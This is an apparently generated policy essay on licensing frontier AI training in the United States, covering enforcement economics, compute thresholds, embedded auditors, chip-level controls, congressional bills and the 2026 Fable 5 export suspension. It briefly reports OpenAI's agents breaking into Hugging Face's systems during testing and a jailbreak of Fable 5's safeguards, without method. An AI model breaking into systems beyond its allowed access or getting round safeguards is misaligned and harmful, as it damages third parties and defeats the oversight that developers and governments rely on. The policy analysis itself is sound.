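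Howard would regulate the use of AI instead. He argues that a model is a mathematical function and cannot hurt anyone until somebody connects it to something, so developing it is not harmful. The line between development and use has become hard to draw. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, while OpenAI was testing an unreleased model. No customer had used the model, and rules for medical or financial applications would not have applied.

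Narayanan and Kapoor worry more about having few models than about who owns them. If thousands of applications rely on one model, one security flaw exposes them all. If every employer screens applicants with the same model, an applicant it rejects once may be rejected everywhere. A few developers would also influence what people may say to a chatbot and what opinions they hear from it. These dangers depend on how many good models people can choose from, so licensing would add to them only if it reduced that number.

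The two have since developed a broader objection. *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in May 2026, argues against giving the government lasting authority over which models companies may release. They consider an intervention extraordinary to the extent that it anticipates harm instead of responding to it, restricts people not directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal democratic procedure. Licensing also relies on a single chokepoint, so one discovery that made training cheap could defeat it. They would rather fund resilience, for instance by paying people to find security flaws in hospitals and power grids, or by screening orders for synthetic DNA.

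A training licence enacted by Congress would be less extraordinary, by their own criteria, than the restrictions they have in mind, because it would go through normal procedure and bind the companies whose haste creates the danger. It would still be precautionary. Resilience is a strong alternative against criminals who have a copy of a model. It helps much less when a developer loses control of its own system, and it does not change developers' reasons to race.

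### Discretion as a weapon

An official who can refuse a licence can also use that power to punish a company for its politics, and delaying the decision may be enough to do so. If a model makes most of its profit in sixteen weeks and an official holds up its release for four, the company could lose a quarter of that time without receiving a refusal it could challenge in court.

The US government has already intervened without a licensing law. Kapoor and Narayanan consider its designation of Anthropic as a supply chain risk a worrying example of control over AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models. The White House had earlier intervened in the release of Anthropic's Mythos model, although it had no specific legal power to block the release and no published threshold. Ball, who had advised the Trump administration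 on AI, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime", as quoted in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*.

These cases make it easier to believe that officials would abuse a licence, but they also weaken the argument for having no law, because officials found other means of control. Ramzanali and Lenhart cite the legal scholars Timothy Meyer and Ganesh Sitaraman, who regard such "presidential regulation" as less transparent, accountable and stable than a statute. A licensing law could require written reasons, set deadlines and allow appeals. It would be an improvement only if it replaced the informal powers, because otherwise officials could use both against a disfavoured company.

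Uniform numerical limits would leave officials less to decide. *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (Common Dreams, 2026) describes one proposal in Amodei's November outline, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a powerful new model may help to develop its successors. If the law set the period at 90 days, an official could not extend it to 150 for one company, and a judge could check the dates. The delay would also affect companies more evenly, because rivals could not use it to overtake a disfavoured company.

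Some discretion would remain. Somebody has to decide which models are powerful enough to fall under the rule and what counts as developing a successor. Inspectors can visit one company weekly and another yearly. Legislators can also aim a uniform number at a particular company, for example by setting a revenue threshold that only it exceeds. A uniform number also doesn't reflect how dangerous a particular model is, so Amodei's outline includes a power to block individual models.

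The power to halt training is the hardest part to design, because any safeguard for a disfavoured company also protects one with a dangerous model. The leaked Anthropic bill would have made political punishment difficult because it required a judge's order and proof of a very large danger, and its critics disliked it for those same requirements. A reasonable compromise would set the ordinary limits on pace as fixed numbers and allow a short emergency halt, which could be extended only after a judge reviewed the evidence. An official could still do some damage to a critic or a rival's friend, but only for a few weeks at a time.

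### What one regulator can know

In his 1945 essay "The Use of Knowledge in Society", the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that no central planner could collect the knowledge that good economic decisions require, because it is scattered among millions of people. Much of it is local, changes quickly or is hard to put into words. For example, a shopkeeper knows about the surplus stock in the back room, and a carrier knows which lorry will return half empty. Hayek concluded that the people who know the local circumstances should make the decisions.

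Applied to AI, the argument is that developers know far more than an official about what their models can do, which experiments are risky and which precautions work. An authority that sets one pace for everyone may choose the wrong one, and no developer will be free to choose a better one. In Gan's model, for example, a risk ceiling intended to cause a one-year delay caused a delay of more than four years when safety research was a quarter as productive as expected.

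Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, argue that powerful AI weakens Hayek's case. Their model has a headquarters and two local managers, each with an asset such as a café. Let λ be the factor by which central direction multiplies the return on a manager's effort, and α the fraction of the ordinary return the manager could get without headquarters. If knowledge can move freely, central ownership is always better when λ is greater than 1 + 3α. With α = 0.2, central direction must raise the return by more than 60% to guarantee this. If the managers' knowledge cannot be transferred, as Hayek believed, local ownership is always better, because headquarters can do nothing with a café it does not know how to run.

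AI changes this by turning local knowledge into data that a company can copy, and by helping headquarters process that data. With N equal branches, of which headquarters can handle only K, the condition becomes λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1)). With ten branches, λ has to exceed about 2.5 if headquarters can handle five of them, and 1.24 if it can handle all ten. Retailers began to centralise long before modern AI. In the 1980s, Mrs. Fields Cookies used a computer system to tell each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples.

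The chapter is about firms, and a regulator differs from a firm's headquarters. Developers keep much of their knowledge as code, logs and test results, which are easier to copy than a shopkeeper's experience, so a regulator of AI is better placed than Hayek's planner in that respect. But developers have good reasons to hide what they know. AI can help an inspector read a million experiment logs, but not the ones a company has withheld, and the inspector may have to rely on a model built by one of the companies under inspection.

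Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list limits to their argument. AI systems often do badly in rare situations with little data, where people still have an advantage, and local decisions may work better in periods of innovation and uncertainty. Both limits apply to frontier AI. An AI catastrophe would be an extreme example of a rare event, and nobody knows how dangerous a system will be before it exists. Hayek was writing about knowledge that was scattered among people, whereas knowledge of a future system's dangers may not exist anywhere yet, so leaving the decision to developers would not make it better informed.

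Separate decisions are valuable when people can learn from one another's mistakes, but much less so when one mistake harms everyone. Suppose three developers each have a 20% chance of misjudging a fatal risk, independently of one another. The chance that at least one misjudges it is 1 − 0.8³, or about 49%. A regulator deciding for all three would do worse only if its own chance of misjudging the risk were higher than that. This calculation covers only decisions that are too lax. If the regulator is too strict, everyone waits for useful products that at least one of the separate developers would probably have released.

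The remaining disagreement is about which mistakes people can undo. *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, makes reducing uncertainty a main aim of policy and rejects drastic measures premised on superintelligence being hard to control. Howard fears that bad regulation can last for decades if somebody profits from it. But Kapoor and Narayanan's own history of encryption is evidence that bad regulation can be reversed. The US government restricted encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some, and courts and officials later rolled the restrictions back. A pacing rule that expired unless Congress renewed it would be even easier to reverse, and the delay would give researchers time to reduce the uncertainty.

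### Fewer racers, more power

An authority that tried to weaken the race by licensing fewer companies would concentrate power further. In Gan's model, two developers race more slowly than three, but those two would also share the market, the political influence and the most capable models. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig describe how economic power can become political power, because large firms have more money for lobbying and AI companies increasingly decide what information people see. Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, takes the dangers of AI seriously but warns that centralising access for safety lets a handful of companies decide who can work at the frontier. His *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution* (2026) proposes a well-funded research commons instead.

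Howard has suggested a way to slow the race without concentrating power, although he does not want to slow it himself. In a June 2026 thread that Willison (2026) reproduces, he proposes that the company with the best model should not use it for frontier research, but everyone else may. He claims that the frontier would then stop advancing by definition. This seems wrong, because a competitor could use the model to build a better one. The new leader would then have to stop using its model for frontier research, and the others could catch up. The rule would therefore prevent a permanent lead more reliably than it would slow development.

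A bargain over antitrust law might spread some of the power differently. AI companies want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate on security. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China’s Open AI Models* proposes granting it to companies that regularly release capable open-weight models after they pass independent risk evaluations. More firms could then build on these models without joining the race at the frontier. But releasing them soon after the leaders' newest models would help rivals catch up and could intensify the race, while releasing them much later would leave the leading companies with most of their power. Nobody can recall an open-weight model, so a mistake in the evaluation would be permanent.

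A common speed limit avoids part of this conflict, since it can slow developers whether there are two or five. An authority could license any company that met its conditions, and weaken the race through the speed limit instead of by restricting the number of licences. It would have more companies to inspect, and each newcomer might add danger, but no company would owe its position to the authority's decision to exclude others.

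## Whether an authority could detect and punish unlicensed training

A speed limit that binds every developer also gives each one a reason to cheat. In Gan's model, a developer that secretly gained a month while its rivals kept to the limit would raise its expected payoff by about 2.75%. A licensing authority would have to catch such breaches often enough, and punish them heavily enough, that cheating would lower a developer's expected payoff. Ostrom added a central authority to the herders' game and worked out how accurate it would need to be.

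### How accurate the authority must be

At first, the authority makes no mistakes and fines every herder who overgrazes 2 units of profit. In the version with two developers, if B holds back, A now earns 9 instead of 11 by racing, which is less than the 10 it earns by holding back too. If B races, A loses 2 by racing and only 1 by holding back. Holding back is better in both cases, so both developers do it, earn 10 each and pay no fines.

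Ostrom then drops the assumption of perfect information. In *Reflections on the commons*, the authority punishes a breach with probability y and mistakenly punishes an obedient herder with probability x. On average, racing costs 2y in fines and holding back costs 2x. Racing still brings in 1 unit more than restraint, whatever the other side does, so restraint is best only if

2(y − x) > 1.

Her example has x = 0.3 and y = 0.7, so the authority judges both the guilty and the innocent correctly 70% of the time. The left side is 0.8, which is too low. A expects 9.6 from racing and 9.4 from restraint if B holds back, and −1.4 and −1.6 if B races. Both developers therefore race and get −1.4 each, which is worse than the zero they would get without any authority. To prevent this, an authority that is equally accurate about the guilty and the innocent has to be right more than 75% of the time.

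An authority that never punished compliant companies would need to catch just over half of all breaches. Each percentage point added to the rate of wrongful punishment raises the required detection rate by one point. Severe enforcement on thin evidence can therefore reduce compliance, because a company that expects a fine whatever it does has little reason to obey.

Ostrom's formula covers only mistakes about who broke the rule. She notes that an authority could also set the limit or the fine at the wrong level, and that it costs money to run and must make sure its own monitors do their job. For AI, the running costs are probably the smallest of these problems, since there are few frontier developers and they already spend heavily on computing.

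### When the prize is larger than any fine

For any fine P and any gain G from racing, the condition becomes P(y − x) > G. Even Ostrom's unreliable authority, with y − x = 0.4, could deter a developer from taking a month's secret lead in Gan's model with a fine of about 7% of the developer's expected payoff.

Deterrence is much harder if a head start could decide the whole contest. Suppose secret training would make a company ten times as valuable, and the most an authority can take is the entire company, including those gains. Even if the authority never punished an innocent developer, it would have to catch more than 90% of breaches. At a lower detection rate, the company's expected value would be higher if it cheated than if it complied. A fine would not deter a company that expected to put itself beyond the reach of the courts.

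The authority can reduce the temptation by taking away the gain, for example by stopping a training run before it finishes. A developer then keeps G only if it escapes detection, and the condition becomes P(y − x) > (1 − y)G. The table gives the amount the fine would have to exceed, as a multiple of the gain.

| Breaches punished (y) | Obedient developers punished (x) | Fine needed if the gain is kept | Fine needed if the gain is lost |
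|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5% | 1.2 | 0.1 |
| 70% | 30% | 2.5 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 5% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 10% | 1% | 11 | 10 |

Ostrom's fine of 2 is too small to deter unlicensed training if the authority is right 70% of the time. It would be enough if the authority also stopped the run, so that a developer lost its gain when caught. Stopping the run helps much less when the authority rarely catches anyone.

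To take away the gain from an unlicensed run, an authority would also have to detect it before training finished. A finished model is a file that a company can copy, and Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, an analysis of how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, considers it an unsolved problem to prove that every copy is gone. Courts usually punish too late to prevent this copying. California, for example, sued OpenAI in November 2026 over incidents that included the July break-in at Hugging Face, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

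### Why large runs are hard to hide

The largest training runs need so much equipment that many people outside the company know about it. To perform 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, a developer would need about 12,000 H100 chips running at full speed, and more in practice because chips rarely run that fast. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements, puts the continuous power draw of 10,000 such chips at about 10 megawatts (MW). It cites an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above that size worldwide, which is probably an undercount. A hundred thousand chips would draw about 130 MW, according to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025). Developers have planned data centres of 1.2 and 1.5 gigawatts, which Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* compares with the world's most power-hungry aluminium smelters.

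An authority could also track advanced AI chips. Barnett reports that a few factories make nearly all of them, and that most of the world's AI computing power is in relatively few large data centres. Scher and colleagues observe that building and running these sites takes researchers, cooling technicians, hardware vendors and many other people, any of whom might talk to an inspector. A company hiding a large training run would have to explain its chip purchases and electricity bills, and keep all these people from talking.

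Monitoring power use alone would raise many false alarms, because chip factories, smelters and university campuses also draw large amounts of electricity around the clock. Suppose one of 1,000 sites hides an unlicensed run, and a test of power use flags 90% of guilty sites and 5% of innocent ones. The authority would have to rule out about 50 innocent sites to find the guilty one. If it inspects sites before it fines anyone, the false alarms add to its costs, but no innocent operator is punished.

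Smaller data centres are much harder to find. *How to Catch a GPU* estimates that 10,000 to 30,000 data centres draw more than 0.1 MW, enough power for about a hundred chips. Hotels, supermarkets and cold-storage warehouses can use similar amounts of power. Chips also become about 1.6 times as energy-efficient each year. If that continues, the same computation will need only a tenth of the power in five years.

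### What a compute threshold misses

A compute threshold defines which runs the authority must look for, but the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling. The MIRI treaty proposal cites a threefold reduction each year, but Barnett lists estimates as high as sixtyfold. A hundredfold reduction would take a little over four years at the threefold rate and about 13 months at the sixtyfold rate. To keep control of the capability, the authority would have to lower its threshold just as quickly. The range is so wide that nobody can responsibly fix a schedule of thresholds years ahead.

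Training may also spread across several sites. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) describes new methods that need less communication between chips, so a single run no longer has to take place in one building. A large company could link several of its data centres, or volunteers could pool computers over the internet. Epoch AI gives the example of a 10-gigawatt run across a dozen linked data centres. These would be huge and easy to find, so the authority would only need to add up the computation across them. Small scattered clusters are harder to find, though *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) argues that whistleblowers and records of who holds each chip could still reveal them. Epoch AI expects developers to build multi-gigawatt sites before they turn to decentralised training.

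The most immediate gap concerns improvements made after the main training run. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025), a Carnegie Endowment paper, uses OpenAI's o1 as its example. OpenAI released o1 in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed a bill that would have regulated models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. OpenAI had improved o1 through reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts at a task, and o1 did better when it had more time to work on a question. The much smaller o1-mini beat many frontier models at mathematics and coding, though it was almost certainly below the bill's threshold.

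Later training used to take about 1% of a model's training computation. Ball and Ramakrishnan write that by mid-2025, industry observers put it at 10 to 20%. Fine-tuning, a further round of training on selected data, typically needs less than 1% of the main run's computation, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). The extra time a model spends on a question is not training, and *Beyond Training* (2026) finds that none of the existing rules based on training computation attaches any duty to it.

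A regulator and a developer could also disagree in good faith about whether the developer has crossed the threshold. Ball and Ramakrishnan ask whether computation should count if a run fails and restarts, or if a developer uses it to generate training data. Different reasonable answers could put the total above or below the threshold. In Ostrom's terms, an unclear counting rule raises x, because the authority may punish a company that believed it was obeying.

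These gaps matter less if the rule covers all of a company's computing power. Under the AI Futures Project's compute minimums, for example, a developer could not do more capability research by moving it from the main run to a later stage. The authority would still have to classify the work, but it would no longer have to decide where training ends.

### The claim that enforcement is infeasible

In their 2023 article for AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that a licensing requirement would not stop malicious actors, who could ignore it. A government could make data centres report customers who used a lot of computing power. But as training became cheaper, the government would have to watch more computers, which would require "increasingly draconian surveillance measures" and unprecedented international cooperation. They gave the example of Falcon, then one of the best open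 language models. Its developers had trained it on 384 chips in two months, which Narayanan and Kapoor estimated cost less than $1 million. The knowledge needed to build such models was already widespread.

They conceded that licensing only the most powerful models might be more feasible, but thought that enforcing this against unwilling developers would still require extraordinary powers. They said such licensing would "at most, buy a few years of time" before too many people could afford to train a model of any given capability.

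Falcon is now a historical example, but training costs have kept falling, so the argument is still nearly as strong against attempts to keep a fixed capability out of everyone's hands. It is weaker against a rule that limits how fast the leading companies advance. A government can find these companies whether or not they cooperate, and a delay of a few years may be enough. Most of the replies to Narayanan and Kapoor concern such companies, and none depends on monitoring every computer.

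### Rules attached to the developer

Ball and Ramakrishnan would apply the rules to companies instead of individual models. Their sample law covers a developer if it spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They compare this with finance, where regulators supervise the whole bank because its products change quickly and a failure anywhere in the business can make a safe product dangerous. The rules could then cover risks that no single model creates, such as a badly guarded research secret or several small models working together.

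Spending is easier to track than computation. Under a spending threshold, a developer could not escape the rules by shifting computation from the main training run to reinforcement learning, and legislators would not have to update the threshold as often.

This reply is the most mature because it needs no new technology and financial regulators already work this way. But it only determines which companies the authority should watch. A covered company could still conceal a training run, so the authority would need someone inside the company or a way to monitor the chips. Ball and Ramakrishnan also leave open how strict the companies' duties should be, and their proposal would allow requirements much weaker than a licence.

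### Auditors inside the company

In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a team from the evaluator METR "employee-like access" (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). METR will publish the results of its risk assessments. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will spend four months inside the company (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week pilot.

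An auditor with full access could compare a company's declared training runs with the work its chips actually do. OpenAI's assessors have much less access. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), a safety researcher says that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four organisations seem to be allowed to talk to employees. Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee the company has not pre-approved. OpenAI responds that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for such work, and that it expects to deepen the arrangement. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but thinks it falls short of the employee-level access that Altman promised in September.

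These assessors study whether models behave as intended and whether safeguards work, and nobody has asked them to look for undeclared training. Their access would be poorly suited to that task, because a company could keep a secret run outside the agreed scope. A licensing authority could require more access, including to chip logs, accounts and any employee, and could pay the auditors itself. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) reports that it is still unsettled who should fund them, what access they should have and whom they should report to.

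Auditors would also make fewer mistakes enforcing a limit on computation than a rule about how dangerous a model is, because they can count computation but have to infer danger from tests. Alex Mallen of the nonprofit Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative beyond the settings of the test. In Ostrom's formula, a licence that depended on such tests would have both a lower y and a higher x than one that limited computation.

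### Employees who report a breach

An undeclared run is hard to hide from the people who work on it. If 200 employees know about one and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99^200, or about 87%. If 20 employees know, it falls to 18%. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* rates human sources, including whistleblowers and interviews, as highly feasible and available in less than a year.

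However, employees do not decide independently whether to report, because one dismissal can frighten all of them. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them believe they were fired for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. Whoever is right, such fear could easily cut each employee's chance of reporting from 1% to 0.1%, which would lower the 87% in the example to 18%.

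A licensing law could protect employees who contact the authority and make retaliation a breach of the licence. It could also reward them, since an engineer who reports a secret run may be giving up a very well-paid career. These measures could take effect long before any new chip could, but they may become less useful if AI systems take over most AI research, because fewer people will need to know about a run.

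### Chips that require a current licence

The other tools help an authority find a breach, while a chip that cannot run without permission would prevent it. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025) propose placing each AI chip, or a group of them, in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second processor, which they call a guarantee processor. This second processor would sit between the AI chip and the outside world and could read everything that goes in or out.

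If the rule required a licence for any run above 10^26 FLOP, the guarantee processors on thousands of chips would exchange signed messages to add up the computation they devote to the same run. If the total was going to pass the limit, they would block the run unless it had a valid licence. They could also prove to an inspector that a model had used less than a given amount of computation, without revealing the exact figure or how the developer had trained the model. Regular software updates, for example every three months, would keep the rules current, and a chip that missed one would stop working. If somebody opened the enclosure, the device would erase its secret signing keys and could also destroy the chip.

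If this worked perfectly, the authority would not need a fine larger than the prize, because a developer could not obtain the prize without a licence. But a faulty update could also stop a company that had done nothing wrong, and whoever controlled the licences could shut down a developer they disliked by letting its licence lapse. Petrie and colleagues suggest that control could rest with anyone from the chip's owner to a group of states that must agree.

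They are confident that some version is technically possible, but several problems remain unsolved. They expect early versions to compromise on security and on how complicated the rules can be. In August 2026, Barnett wrote that mechanisms for monitoring chips still had to advance beyond prototypes and demonstrations. Chips already in use would remain outside the system until their owners replaced them. A national authority that began work in 2027 would have to rely on inspectors and records for its first years.

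### Known leaders and later entrants

Ball and Ramakrishnan estimate that the United States has five to ten frontier developers. An authority would know their names, data centres and chip suppliers, and could place auditors in every company. The developers also have revenue, staff and customers to lose. Ostrom's condition seems achievable for these companies if the auditors have real access and the authority can stop a run early. Capability research disguised as something permitted would be the hardest breach to prove, since a large undeclared run would leave too many traces to hide.

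The authority would be far less likely to detect a developer it had never heard of, and could not collect a large fine from one with few assets. At first, this would matter little to the race, because no unknown company can match the leaders without buying thousands of chips. It would matter more the longer the leaders held back. If they stood still, a developer with a hundredth of their computing power could catch up in 13 months to just over four years at the rates of progress above. Catching up would probably take longer in practice, because many improvements come from the leaders, and the rule would slow those improvements.

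Theft could reduce that time to zero. Barnett notes that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, but a small cluster can run the finished model. A thief would therefore not need a training run that anyone could detect. Making strong security a condition of the leading developers' licences would do more to stop this kind of entrant than searching for hidden data centres.

A spending trigger would bring most legitimate newcomers under the authority before they reached the frontier, because it covers a company as soon as it plans to spend $1 billion in the current year. The trigger would fail once a few million dollars was enough to match the leading developers that the authority was holding back. The authority would then have to choose between letting those developers advance again and adopting the broad surveillance that Narayanan and Kapoor warned about.

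## Who could license training in the United States

As of early December 2026, American developers don't need a license to train a frontier model. Congress could pass a law requiring one, the president could try to require one by interpreting an existing law broadly, and a state could require one of developers under its jurisdiction. The president and several states took some control over frontier AI during the year, and members of Congress proposed more, but nobody has limited how fast developers may train.

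### Three bills in Congress

The main federal bills would each give power to a different part of the executive branch. Senator Bernie Sanders (I) and Representative Greg Casar (D) would give it to a new cabinet-level agency, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) to the Secretary of Commerce, and Senators Josh Hawley (R) and Richard Blumenthal (D) to the Department of Energy.

| Bill | Who decides | What a developer needs approval for | Limit on speed | Penalty | Status |
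|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) | New federal agency | Advanced development, which would face review after a pause | A full pause until rules exist; a permanent ban on superintelligence | Up to 20 years in prison; "corporate death penalty" | Before the House |
| FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) | Secretary of Commerce | Nothing in advance, but the Secretary can suspend a model | None | Up to $10 million a day and 10 years in prison for defying a suspension | In committee; Trahan is rewriting it |
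| Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act (S. 2938) | Secretary of Energy | Release of a model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP, which requires taking part in federal tests | None | At least $1 million a day | In committee since September 2025 |

The Sanders–Casar bill comes closest to a training licence. According to *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary of their plan, the bill would halt advanced AI development until the new agency has written rules and set up a way to review models. The pause would stop all developers equally. The summary leaves open what happens afterwards. The agency might require a permit for each training run and limit the pace, or it might approve every developer with good precautions, in which case the race would resume.

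Sanders and Casar define superintelligence more broadly than the MIRI treaty does. Their bill covers any system that matches human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A court might decide that some models already on the market qualify, and the agency would then have to supervise their destruction. When the sponsors announced the bill in September, after the Hugging Face break-in, it was unclear how much support it would attract, according to Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026).

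A bill from Hawley and Blumenthal would make developers submit their most powerful models for government testing before putting them on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The Energy Department would have 90 days to set up the programme. Violations would carry a fine of at least $1 million a day, according to LegisLetter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025). But the bill does not require developers to pass the tests, and it does not stop a company from using an untested model to build the next one.

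### A power to suspend one model

Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would license independent verification organisations to assess developers, but would not license the developers themselves. A developer with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years would have to hire one of these organisations to judge whether its precautions were good enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. This resembles Ball's plan for private certifiers, except that the largest developers could not opt out.

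An assessor that discovers an imminent catastrophic risk must report it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary can then suspend the development, release or internal use of the model. The bill sets the same threshold for catastrophic harm as Anthropic's leaked bill (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage). It covers more causes, however, including chemical and nuclear weapons and crimes such as theft that a model commits without human supervision.

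Suppose the Secretary serves a provisional order on 1 March. The developer has until 11 March to request a hearing. If it requests one that day, the Secretary must decide by 10 April. The provisional order lapses on 15 April unless a final order has replaced it. A final order issued on 10 April would last until 9 July, and the Secretary could renew it for another 90 days by making a new finding. No court can lift the provisional order, though the developer can challenge the constitutionality of the law itself. Once the order is final, a federal court in Washington can set it aside if it is arbitrary or unlawful.

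Anthropic's bill would have required a judge's order before the government could act, whereas Obernolte and Trahan would let it act at once and leave the developer to sue later. Acting at once is much safer if the danger is real, but 45 days is a large part of the few months in which a new model earns most of its money.

To prevent some forms of evasion, the bill would extend a suspension order to modified versions of the suspended model and to any later model trained in substantial part on its outputs. It also counts computation used for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, as well as for the original training run, when determining which models are large enough to fall under the law.

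Officials could raise the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations but not lower it. As training methods improve, equally dangerous models will need fewer operations and fall below the threshold, and only Congress could bring them back under the law.

The FRONTIER Act would do little about the race between developers. The Secretary needs evidence that a particular model presents an imminent danger to suspend it, and may have no such evidence against a developer that is simply advancing too fast. A suspension also delays only one company while its rivals continue. To slow all of them, the Secretary would have to find an imminent danger at each.

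### What the November elections changed

Democrats will control both houses of Congress from January 2027. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports a majority of 56 to 44 in the Senate and at least 259 to 173 in the House. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres had strongly influenced their choice.

These majorities are not large enough to enact a licensing law without Republican help. Ending a Senate filibuster takes 60 votes, so the Democrats would need four Republicans even if they all voted together. President Trump could still veto the bill, and overriding him would take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican House members. In March, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", which gives little reason to expect Trump to sign a limit on training.

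The existing bills had not made much progress either. The last recorded action on the Hawley–Blumenthal bill was its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in September 2025. The FRONTIER Act was still before the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September 2026, according to LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act*. All three bills lapse when the present Congress ends in early January, so their sponsors would have to introduce them again.

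Trahan is already reworking the FRONTIER Act and may go ahead without Obernolte, who has not endorsed her changes. Her version would add disclosure and audit requirements for recursive self-improvement, where AI systems help build new models with little human involvement. Officials could see whether a developer's research was accelerating, but they would have no new power to slow it. The new Congress also has to settle who will write the law. Lau and colleagues report that Hakeem Jeffries, the expected Speaker, has not ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders are lobbying against one to protect their jurisdictions.

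### The suspension of Fable 5

The claim that the president already licenses AI models rests mainly on events in June 2026. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order asking developers to let the government examine advanced models up to 30 days before giving them to "trusted partners". *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) describes a classified testing process that the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the cybersecurity agency CISA were to develop. Participation was voluntary, and the White House disclaimed any mandatory licensing, according to Transformer's *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*.

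Ten days later, on 12 June, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter citing national security authorities, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic had to suspend access to its new Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. It could not tell foreign users from Americans in real time, so it disabled both models for all customers.

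The government did not publish the letter or explain its reasons at the time, but a US official confirmed that Commerce had sent it, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026). The letter named the two models and required a licence for them, according to a Harvard Law Review essay. Just Security considered the Export Control Reform Act the most likely legal basis. American export rules cover technology as well as goods. Under these rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as an export to that person's country, known as a deemed export.

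Officials seem to have acted on a warning from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, who reportedly told Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent about a jailbreak, a way to get round Fable 5's safeguards. The administration asked Anthropic to withdraw the models voluntarily and imposed the controls after Amodei refused. In Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension*, an export lawyer reconstructs the government's case: if officials believed the jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous cyber capabilities, the cautious course was to stop access at once and settle the technical argument later.

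Anthropic argued that the jailbreak was narrow and that the same method worked on other companies' models. If so, the suspension made nobody safer, because an attacker could switch to another model. The Center for Data Innovation's *How Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* (2026) proposes requiring officials to show first that a capability is not already available from open-weight or foreign models. This would prevent some pointless suspensions, but it would also make a dangerous model harder to stop once a rival had released a similar one, which may happen within months in a race.

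The legal dispute is about what counts as releasing technology. Export rules do not treat a program's secrets as released merely because someone could extract them with great effort. According to the Harvard Law Review essay, there is no reason to treat a chatbot differently just because users could distil it, meaning train a copy on its answers. The law professor Alan Rozenshtein has suggested that each answer might be controlled technology, but the essay argues that the letter was aimed at the models, not at particular answers. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026), Rozenshtein found the legal authority plausible and the facts unclear.

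The two sides settled before any court ruled on the question. White House officials at first demanded a guarantee that nobody could circumvent the safeguards on any of Anthropic's frontier models, but security experts thought such a guarantee might be impossible. On 26 June, the Commerce Department allowed about 100 vetted companies, federal agencies and national laboratories to use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June it lifted the remaining controls. By then, Anthropic had blocked the jailbreak. The Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote to Anthropic that the department "reserves the right to reevaluate" if the company failed to meet its commitments.

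### Whether this amounts to licensing

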